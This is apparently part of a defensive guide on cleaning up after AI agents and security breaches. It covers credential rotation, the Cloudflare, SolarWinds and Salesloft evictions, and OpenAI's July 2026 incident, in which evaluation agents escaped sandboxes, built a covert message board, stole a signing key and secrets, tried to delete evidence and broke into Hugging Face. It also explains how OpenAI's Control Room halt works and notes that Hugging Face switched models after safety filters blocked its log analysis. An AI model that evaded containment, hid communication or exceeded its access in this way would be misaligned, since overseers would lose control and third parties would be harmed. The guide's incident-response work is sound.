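| Script, cron entry and server | Transfer | A finance analyst accepts them, and the team pays for the server |
| Test copy of the database | Delete | Check first that nobody else uses it |
| Auditor's download link | Let expire | Confirm the expiry date |
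| The agent's database login | Replace | Create a new login for the report, then revoke the old one |
| Webhook that starts the agent | Remove | Send an email to the analyst when the script fails |
| Commentary from the language model | Remove | Rewrite it later if the team misses it |

Letting an item expire is suitable only if it has a definite end date and can do no harm before then. If a link exposes customers' addresses, for example, the operator should revoke it immediately.

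The analyst should accept the job explicitly, after seeing what data it reads, who receives the report and what the server costs. An email announcing the new owner is not enough, because the analyst may never read it. If nobody accepts within, say, two weeks, the operator can switch the job off and keep a copy of the script for a while in case someone asks for it.

The new database login should belong to an account the finance team controls and should allow the script only to read sales figures. Using the analyst's personal login would be quicker, but the report would stop when the analyst left and the company closed the account. South similarly advises companies not to tie agent management closely to one user's workflow.

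The operator then revokes the old login, disables the agent's identity and waits for the next report. If the report arrives, the script no longer depends on the login or the identity. Otherwise, an owner can re-enable the identity while someone looks for the missing permission. The operator should delete the identity only after every transferred job has run at least once, because a deleted identity can be restored for only 30 days. With a quarterly job, for example, that period could end before anyone discovered that the job still needed the identity.

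The test should also come before the last step of South's off-boarding process, which is removing the identity from every connected system. If the operator suspects that someone has compromised the agent, they should instead disable the identity and revoke the login immediately, even if the finance team goes without its report for a few days.

Finally, the operator records who decided on each item, who accepted the job, which credentials changed and when the next review is due. Entra's audit log contains only some of this information. For example, when someone deletes a blueprint and Entra then deletes its identities, the log lists the actor as "Delete Agent Identities Task" instead of the person who made the decision.

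### Prompts that outlast the reset

The commentary is the riskiest part of the report to transfer. Each night the script sends a language model the sales figures and a prompt that the agent wrote during the old run. If the agent copied an injected instruction into that prompt, the instruction will survive the reset, as it would in a rule file, and the model will receive it every night. After the transfer, the job would also have a login that the finance team had approved.

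The webhook could do more harm because it starts an agent that can use tools. If the new owner keeps it and connects it to a new agent, the first message that agent receives would be whatever the old agent wrote into the script, and the operator's reset would have achieved little.

Somebody therefore has to read the script and all the text it sends to a model. A finance analyst may not be able to judge the code, so a developer should check it while the analyst decides whether the team needs the report. Entra divides work between an owner and a sponsor in much the same way.

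Removing the commentary leaves an ordinary program that follows the same instructions each night. If the team wants the commentary back, a person can write a new prompt for a model without tools. A job that needs an agent should get a new one, with its own identity and sponsor and without the old agent's notes.

The developer should also check the script for the blueprint's credentials, since a program that has them may be able to create new agent identities. Microsoft's access policies for agents do not apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create these identities, but disabling the blueprint prevents it from creating more.

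### Whether owners will keep checking

South warns that users who face thousands of permission requests will start approving them by reflex. A new owner, such as an analyst asked to accept 40 jobs in one afternoon, might do the same.

One remedy is to make access expire unless someone renews it. In Entra, an administrator can give an agent an access package, a bundle of permissions with an end date. The sponsor gets a notice before that date and can request an extension, which may need other people's approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. A sponsor can still renew without thinking, but asking them who used the report in the past month would at least require them to check.

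This remedy covers only some kinds of access. Access packages can contain group memberships, permissions to use applications and Entra administrative roles, but not a database password that the agent created for itself.

An agent can also lose its active sponsor over time. Rencore, which sells software for managing Microsoft services, warns that if a sponsor's account is disabled, reviews go to an account that nobody can respond from. Naming a group as a second sponsor helps, but a group alone is a poor choice because each member may expect another to act. Microsoft is previewing policies that can require a minimum number of sponsors and send them regular requests to confirm that the agent is still needed.

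Another preview policy notifies owners after an agent identity has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. According to *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026), the policy needs no premium licence, and administrators can exclude seasonal agents. The policy would probably miss a nightly reporting job that still used the agent's identity, because the job would sign in every night even if nobody read the reports.

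Reviews also take time. A company with 2,000 agents that spent ten minutes reviewing each one twice a year would need about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one person's work. In May 2026, Microsoft staff said companies still handled these reviews manually. The newer policies can send reminders and enforce deadlines, but a person still has to decide whether each agent is useful.

The most practical way to save time is probably to give every job an end date when the agent creates it. According to TianPan.co, users who are asked when a recurring job should stop tend to say it should keep running. The operator's software could therefore set a default term, such as 90 days, and delete any job that nobody renews. Some useful jobs would stop by mistake, but a finance team that reads its report every morning would notice a missing one the same day. Backups need a longer term and reminders to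 several people, because people may not notice a missing backup until they need it.

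## How breached companies remove intruders, from SolarWinds to Salesloft

Removing an intruder, which security teams call eviction, resembles a full reset of an agent, but the company has to allow for the intruder having hidden something. An operator handing over an agent's nightly report usually doesn't. The company has to find every account, key and scheduled program that could let the intruder back in, and one omission can undo the rest of the work. Some breached companies have published detailed accounts of what they missed.

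### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare runs a global network that protects and speeds up websites. In October 2023, someone broke into Okta, which manages logins for Cloudflare and many other companies, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare intended to rotate them all, which means replacing each credential and revoking the old one. Two days after discovering the attack, Cloudflare (2023) announced that its rapid response had kept customer information and systems safe.

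It had missed four credentials out of thousands, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. Staff had left these four in place because they believed nothing used them:

- A token for the Moveworks service, which gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, including its internal wiki and bug database.
- A service account for the Smartsheet application, with administrator rights over the bug database.
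- A service account that could read Cloudflare's source code.
- A service account for an AWS environment that held no sensitive data.

Cloudflare had rotated well over 99% of the stolen credentials, but the intruder got in with the four that remained. On 14 November the intruder began testing them, and by the next day was reading the wiki and the bug database. On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, which provided a way back in if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, on the Atlassian server. By then, rotating the four credentials would not have been enough to keep the intruder out.

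An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled the Smartsheet account at 16:35 and the fake employee's account at 17:23, and blocked the intruder's known IP addresses at 21:31. But Sliver was still on the server. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, more than 17 hours after the team disabled the second account, and Cloudflare removed Sliver at 11:59.

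Companies often leave old credentials in place because they don't know what will stop working without them. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells software for finding such secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But fear of breaking something is a poor reason to keep a credential that the company believes is unused, because revoking it will either break nothing or reveal that it was still in use.

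### Cloudflare's second clean-up

From 27 November to 5 January, a large part of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on a second clean-up, called Code Red. They rotated every production credential, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder. They also reinstalled the software on every machine in the company's global network and restarted each machine. Staff searched for new accounts and for keys that colleagues had left in bug reports or source code.

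The intruder had tried and failed to reach a server in a São Paulo data centre that wasn't yet in use. Cloudflare sent the data centre's equipment back to the manufacturers and replaced it even though they found nothing wrong.

This went far beyond what the logs showed the intruder had reached. Cloudflare took the extra steps in case it had overlooked something in the logs, since the intruder had been reading about how the network worked. The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Much of the work looks unnecessary in hindsight, but CrowdStrike finished its investigation only after the main effort had ended.

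### The order of work after SolarWinds

In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations used to monitor their networks. The code let them into the systems of several US government agencies and private companies. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) told federal agencies how to remove these intruders. CISA is the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its guidance has three phases:

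1. **Find the full extent.** The agency traces each credential on the SolarWinds server to the systems it opened, then does the same for the credentials on those systems. If the agency can't confirm that all the activity was harmless, it should assume the intruder has the server's highest level of administrator access.
2. **Cut off access and rebuild.** The agency disconnects its network from the internet and removes the malware it has found. It then rebuilds altered machines, changes all passwords, revokes cloud tokens, restarts every computer and verifies each task.
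3. **Reconnect and watch.** Senior leaders decide when to reconnect. Staff then monitor the network closely for weeks, because these intruders had shown great patience.

CISA says that if an intruder has administrator credentials, fixing accounts or servers one at a time will probably fail, because the intruder can use whatever access remains to create new ways in. CISA also tells staff to plan the eviction over channels the intruder can't read. At Cloudflare, for example, the intruder opened bug-database entries about rotating secrets and the response to the Okta breach.

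In the second phase, an agency should rebuild infected machines before it changes passwords, because an intruder who still controls a machine can capture the new password as someone types it. CISA also has agencies revoke Microsoft 365 tokens after the work on administrator accounts. An intruder who still had one of those accounts could obtain new tokens.

The agency has to reset the password of an account named krbtgt twice. In many Windows networks, a system called Active Directory issues tickets that prove who a user is, and it protects them with a key derived from that password. Anyone who steals the key can make a valid ticket for any user. Active Directory also keeps the account's previous password, so tickets made with the stolen key can still work after one reset. The agency must wait until the first reset has reached every server that issues tickets before doing the second.

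The whole process requires disconnecting from the internet for three to five days. According to CISA, an agency can keep unaffected computers online if it can reliably identify every compromised machine and account and take those offline. Identifying them all is difficult because an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user.

### When to act before the search is complete

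Investigating first gives an intruder more time. That was a reasonable tradeoff after SolarWinds, because the intruders were spies who in many cases may already have had access for months. CISA gave agencies until mid-July 2021, two months after it published the guidance, or 90 days from discovering further intruder activity.

Other intruders do their damage much faster. In a separate break-in in August 2025, one copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). A careful investigation could not have finished in that time. On 3 December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA now also wants quicker action against AI agents used in attacks.

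In 2023, Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account 35 minutes after the alert, before it had found the fake employee or removed Sliver. This could have warned the intruder, but waiting could have led to worse damage because the intruder had just added the account to an administrator group. Nothing in the report by Prince and colleagues suggests that acting early made the intruder harder to remove.

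Whether to remove an intruder at once or investigate first depends on how much harm they can do during the investigation and whether acting early would alert them and help them hide. If harm is under way, the defender should stop it immediately and then search for any other access the intruder has, because a team may close the account that set off the alert and consider the job done.

### Which tokens Salesloft revoked and what remained

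The August 2025 break-in began at Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Its Drift chatbot runs on its customers' websites. These companies connected Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows (programs that GitHub runs automatically). The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

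On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This disabled the stolen tokens for hundreds of companies at once, before some of them knew about the theft. Cloudflare, for example, heard about it three days later.

However, in that day's notice, Salesloft said customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. It asked the others to reconnect but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Eight days later, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read a few customers' email. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

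| What needed revoking | Who could revoke it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for all customers | 20 August |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google accounts | Google, for affected users | By 28 August |
| API keys that customers had given Drift | Each customer, in each connected application | From late August, on Salesloft's advice |
| Keys and passwords in the stolen data | The customer or company that controlled each one | As each victim found them |

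The last row was the hardest to complete. The intruder was mainly looking for credentials, and customers had pasted some into support messages. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but rotated them all. It couldn't rotate other companies' credentials, so it urged customers to change any they had shared in those messages.

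Victims also couldn't rely on being notified that they were affected. Elastic received no notice, but it investigated anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

The Drift theft may also have led to a break-in that autumn at Gainsight, one of its victims, whose software also connects to Salesforce. According to the security research group Unit 42, the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets stolen through Drift to breach Gainsight and reach the systems of another 285 Salesforce customers. If the claim is true, the clean-up after Drift missed at least one important secret.

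Salesloft's request to reconnect was also risky, because reconnecting gave Drift new tokens before Salesloft had rebuilt Drift's systems. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so the intruder may still have been able to reach the new tokens of customers who reconnected promptly. Salesforce soon disabled the connection, and Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesloft hasn't reported any theft of the new tokens, but following CISA's order and cleaning the system before issuing new secrets would have avoided the risk.

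### Newer guidance on eviction and AI agents

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced free software for planning an eviction. The defender describes what the intruder did, in ordinary words or with codes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The software then finds suitable countermeasures in a database of more than 100 and produces a plan the defender can edit. CISA developed it because organisations had struggled to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

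Such a plan depends on what the defender has found. For example, the software could remind a company to rotate its stolen credentials, but staff could still skip four of them because they wrongly believed those four were unused.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers incidents caused by the AI agent itself. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. "Super intelligence" is its term for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests.

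Much of its advice would make a later reset easier. It recommends that developers discard infrastructure after one use where possible, give each agent only the access it needs, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. It also recommends that they map and restrict every way an agent could persist, both on their own systems and on other organisations'.

The guidance singles out two of these: an agent might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or it might find a way to run a model that nobody monitors. Either would be more serious than a forgotten script, which only repeats its instructions, because a model could choose new actions after the operator had stopped the original agent.

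After an incident, developers should collect evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. If the agent ran in a disposable sandbox, they can save a copy of the sandbox's disk as evidence before deleting the sandbox.

The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to. It counts actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so an injected agent wouldn't normally qualify, but the operator would still need to do much the same clean-up. More detailed advice may follow, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the institute's general incident-response guidelines as future work.

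### Which lessons apply to agents

The Cloudflare and Salesloft cases suggest several additions to an agent's reset. The operator should revoke even the credentials that seem unused, look for accounts the agent created with its credentials, and search its notes and messages for copied keys. The operator should issue new credentials only once the systems that will hold them are clean. Watching the audit logs for a while afterwards is also worthwhile, because a leftover job that runs once a month may not show up on the first day.

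An operator can prepare for a reset, which gives it a large advantage over a breached company. Its software can tag an agent's resources and record its sessions from the start, whereas an intruder doesn't label what they create. Cloudflare rotated more than 5,000 credentials because it couldn't be certain which ones the intruder had seen. But if an agent has worked only in its own cloud account, the operator can empty that account and rotate the few outside credentials the agent received.

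Isolating an agent in a sandbox also lets the operator disconnect it immediately, because doing so interrupts only that agent's work. A government agency, by contrast, had to plan carefully before disconnecting its whole network for days. Once the sandbox is disconnected, the operator can look for scripts and keys outside it.

Most agents aren't trying to hide, so the operator usually doesn't need to plan the cleanup in secret, and the agent's own records are a useful guide to what it did. A transcript can still be incomplete, for example if a script created more resources after the conversation ended, so the operator should compare it with the audit logs of the services involved.

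These advantages shrink if the agent used an employee's login or could reach the whole company network, and even more if it broke its limits or hid what it was doing. In that case, the operator can't trust the agent's records and should treat the agent much like a human intruder, as OpenAI found when it had to clean up its research environment in July 2026.

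## OpenAI's clean-ups of its research environment in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security evaluations got out of their sandboxes and reached other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI cleaned up its research environment twice that month. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, after the first clean-up, and agents had outside access again just after midnight. The second clean-up was much larger, and responders were still finding leftovers more than a week after it began.

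OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It had brought in CrowdStrike, which also investigated Cloudflare's break-in, to help check the main findings.

### The package server that connected the runs

Each evaluation ran in a separate container created for that run, but many of the containers got their software from the same server. That server ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that stores software packages and supplies them to other machines. Many runs also used the same Artifactory login.

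Files that agents saved on this server stayed there after a run ended. In May, an agent that was missing a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts on the server and then installed plugins, which let them run commands on it.

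A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and it continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

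### The first clean-up, 5 to 7 July

Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account, unauthorised package repositories, the plugins and several changed settings. Together, these showed that agents had controlled the server as administrators. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI also deleted the agents' messages, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

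OpenAI mentions one unauthorised account among the responders' findings, but its timeline lists two that agents had created. Rebuilding the server made a complete list of these accounts less important, because a new server doesn't contain the old accounts, including any that nobody noticed, unless someone copies the old user database to it.

The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. That afternoon, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

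At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Unlike in the Cloudflare case, OpenAI reports no surviving credential and attributes the new access to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Some of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the earlier outside access were available. Later on 8 July, agents using this model found a new way to leave messages on the server.

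Willison dates the start of that model's training to 11 June, more than three weeks before the first clean-up. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that some models had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. It thinks this probably made the message board a more obvious idea during the evaluations.

The earlier cases didn't include leftover habits from training, which are stored in the model's weights. Clearing the context window, revoking credentials and rebuilding a server don't change the weights, so every new agent that uses the model starts with the same habits.

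The first clean-up seems to have dealt properly with what responders had found, but the decision to resume was weaker. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. So they had little reason to ask what the model in training had learned from it. The three failed attempts on 6 July were also limited evidence, because they didn't test for other flaws in the same server. Following CISA's advice after SolarWinds, to find the full extent of an intrusion before rebuilding, would have delayed the evaluations but might have exposed both problems.

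### Why a stolen signing key survives the deletion of accounts

On 13 July, agents copied the key that the rebuilt server used to sign administrators' tokens, so the first clean-up had not missed this key.

Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation run found signing-key material in a part of the server's package cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier runs had left it there, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. The agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

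These tokens are self-contained credentials, so anyone with the signing key can write a new one that the server will accept.

Suppose responders delete every unauthorised account and revoke every token that the server has issued. Five minutes later, an agent that still has the signing key signs a new token with administrator rights. The server has no record of issuing this token, so the responders couldn't have revoked it individually. The agent uses it to create another account, and the responders have to start again. Checking that the account named in a token exists wouldn't stop the agent, because it can name a real administrator.

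OpenAI points out that agents able to make new credentials this way didn't need to keep a program running on the server. A search for suspicious processes could therefore have found nothing even though the agents could still get back in at any time.

To end this access, an operator has to create a new signing key and make the server reject anything signed with the old one. This also disables legitimate tokens, so staff and programs have to get new ones. Deleting the cached copy of the key is worthwhile but not enough, because someone may have another copy. In this case, agents had also sent the key to an outside site. As with Salesloft's new tokens, the operator should clean the server before creating the new key.

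### Why the new runs weren't independent

The agents that found the key on 19 July used a different model from the one behind most of the earlier activity. They had a new container and an empty context window, but they still benefited from the earlier theft because its results were on a server that both runs could use.

On 10 July, an agent had also posted 14 Hugging Face logins to the message board, where agents in later evaluations could find them. Stopping that agent and deleting its container would have left the logins available to the next agent.

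The message board also made the evaluations less useful. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw itself, but if an agent can read what others have discovered, its result may partly reflect their work. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved, although these made up 22% of all tasks (198 of 898).

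An operator who wants independent runs therefore has to reset the services the sandboxes share. A package server, for example, could be read-only for agents, or each run could have its own temporary copy. Temporary copies cost more but let the operator delete anything an agent writes to them.

### The second clean-up, from 19 July

A monitoring alert on 19 July began the second response. OpenAI's timeline shows how much agents did before responders started to stop the runs:

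| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI keeps keys and passwords |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:11 | Someone deletes pods and disks that agents had created |
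| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account from 16:48 |

The five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops made the clean-up much larger. Anyone who reads a secret has a copy of it, so its owner has to treat it as stolen. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Willison notes that OpenAI started revoking affected credentials on 19 July, but neither he nor OpenAI says how many it replaced.

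OpenAI doesn't identify who deleted the pods and disks at 17:11. The agents may have done it, because responders began stopping the runs only 26 minutes later. If so, responders found only some of the pods the agents had created. Responders need audit logs in such a case because a list of current resources doesn't include those an agent has already deleted.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents. Investigators could still read the messages because responders had disabled the repositories instead of deleting them.

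OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and removed the footholds it had found. It then began rebuilding the whole cluster, the database and the storage systems. This was sensible because reinstalling only the known machines would have relied on OpenAI having identified every compromised one.

Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them and learned that the company had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

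### The package server and the public load balancers

OpenAI first blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment. After that, a token signed with the stolen key would have had no Artifactory server to open there. OpenAI doesn't mention replacing the key. If it wasn't replaced, any other server that accepted it would have remained exposed, though there may have been none.

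Removing the server also made useless the access tokens that agents had obtained for it on 9 July. The agents hadn't managed to turn these into administrator rights, but the tokens could have worked until July 2027 if no one had acted.

During the activity on 19 July, agents also created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. These accept traffic from the internet and distribute it among the servers behind them, so they may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to outsiders.

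OpenAI reports that it introduced controls to prevent the creation of such load balancers, but it doesn't report deleting the existing ones. The rebuild may have removed them, depending on how the agents had created them. Kubernetes can create a load balancer for an application and delete it with that application. But if an agent creates one directly through the cloud provider, deleting the cluster may leave it in place. The safest approach is to list every load balancer in the cloud account and explain or delete each one.

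### Shutting down the models

OpenAI decided to stop the research models as well as their runs, whereas an operator can usually stop an ordinary agent's run and keep using the model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of models involved, and OpenAI had restricted access to the models' weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it.

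Four days later, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in its training. It belonged to the same family and had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain how responders missed it. A search for busy workloads could easily miss a rarely used model, just as Cloudflare's staff overlooked credentials they thought were unused. Comparing the list of running models with the list of all saved checkpoints would be more reliable.

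OpenAI moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps also help keep a researcher who doesn't know about the incident from loading an old copy for a new experiment.

### Slower restarts and faster stops

OpenAI was more careful about restarting work after the second clean-up. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI immediately paused its use of its most advanced models for research runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. Staff then decided separately whether each workload could resume. Many workloads for Astra, a model then in development, were still waiting for stronger safeguards in mid-August.

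The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that accounts hold even when they don't need them. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions around the sandbox and the cluster. If agents compromise one layer, the other should still contain them, which would also limit what responders have to search and rebuild.

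Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was also developing tools to stop evaluations by workload type, agent type or task, so that responders wouldn't have to find every run individually. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

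The arrangements failed early on, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August.

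OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November it announced a central system for stopping research jobs, described in *Control Room*. The system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes this halt in a wider set of controls, along with training without an internet connection.

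### How the 35-second halt works

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Control Room stops an agent by cutting off its access to new model output, which the agent has to request before each step. When the monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. At the agent's next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The block can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because earlier permission checks are cached, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

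This doesn't require the agent's cooperation or a stop function in the researcher's own program, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, points out. If Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off, the software refuses requests until Control Room is working again. A fault in Control Room can therefore interrupt harmless research, but if requests still went through while it was down, an agent would have a reason to disable it.

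The 35 seconds start with the decision to stop the job and exclude the time needed to notice or investigate a problem, so they aren't directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September. OpenAI has also tried to shorten those earlier stages. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now stops the job automatically and calls the security staff.

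### What a halt doesn't clean up

A halt soon after the alert at 12:03 on 19 July could have prevented most of the events in the timeline above. It would have done nothing about the signing key that agents had stolen six days earlier. Control Room prevents an agent from choosing new actions, but the results of its earlier actions remain:

| Leftover of the kind found in July | Its condition after a halt | What responders still have to do |
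|---|---|---|
| Pods with running programs | The programs continue | Delete the pods or rebuild the cluster |
| Administrator accounts | Anyone with the login can use them | Delete the accounts |
| Stolen signing key | Its holder can make new tokens | Replace the key and reject the old one |
| Copied secrets | They work until they expire | Replace each secret and revoke the old one |
| Public load balancers | They still accept traffic | Delete them |
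| Messages and files in a shared cache | Agents in the next run can read them | Save a copy as evidence, then delete them |
| Other copies of the model | Jobs that nobody has halted can use them | Find the copies and restrict access |

An action already in progress, such as an order to a cloud provider for a new server, may also finish.

Control Room can refuse a leftover script's request to one of OpenAI's research models if the request belongs to the halted job, but it can't refuse requests to another company's model. The agent in September was sending its questions to an outside chatbot, and a script with the same access could have kept sending them after OpenAI stopped the agent. To stop the requests, responders would have to cut the script's network connection or end the script.

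## Hugging Face's reconstruction of an agent's actions from logs

OpenAI's responders had to find the agents' accounts, pods and load balancers before they could delete them. Asking an agent what it made is the quickest way to find out and a reasonable start for an ordinary reset, but its answer will often be incomplete.

### Why an agent's own list is not enough

During a long run, the software around the model may replace older messages in the context window with a summary. A summary such as "set up monitoring" can leave out the name of a server. After a reset, the agent has only the notes that the earlier run saved.

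Some leftovers never enter the context window. A script can create files or servers while the agent is doing something else, and a tool can wrongly report success, as Claude Code's stop function did in the tests by Li and colleagues.

An agent can also be mistaken about where it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into real companies' systems during tests. Their instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, so for most of each run they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. If asked what it had changed outside the test, such a model might honestly have answered "nothing".

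Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of the public traces of the July break-in, reports that agents tried to delete evidence. An operator therefore needs records that the agent can't edit.

### Which logs Hugging Face used

Hugging Face didn't learn until 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's, so it couldn't ask them anything and had to work from logs. It published the resulting timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

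The agents had worked from a code sandbox that belonged to a customer of another cloud provider, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it linked the log entries to shell commands and to answers the agents had submitted to their evaluation. The company then matched the entries with its own logs from the pods (the machines that process datasets) and the API (the interface that programs use to reach its services).

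Matching the agent's logs with those of the services it contacted helps an investigator tell which of its attempted actions succeeded. If the sandbox's log contains a request for a file at 14:03:10 and the API's log has a download of that file one second later, the request almost certainly worked. The sandbox's entry alone would show only that the agent had made the request.

Hugging Face was fortunate that the sandbox still existed. An operator investigating its own agent should already have these logs if its software copied them elsewhere before the platform deleted the machine.

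The logs also helped connect the two companies' investigations. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had found the stolen credentials, the name of OpenAI's package server, and an outside storage account that OpenAI was also investigating.

### How a language model analysed the logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company ran its own agents over the whole log because its 17,600 entries were impractical to read by hand. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted technical signs of the intrusion, listed the credentials involved and separated real effects from decoy activity. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

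The list of credentials mattered most for the clean-up, but it was easy to get wrong because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually found by reproducing the encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets from the first search, the rest would have kept working.

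Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with models hosted by other companies, but the models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

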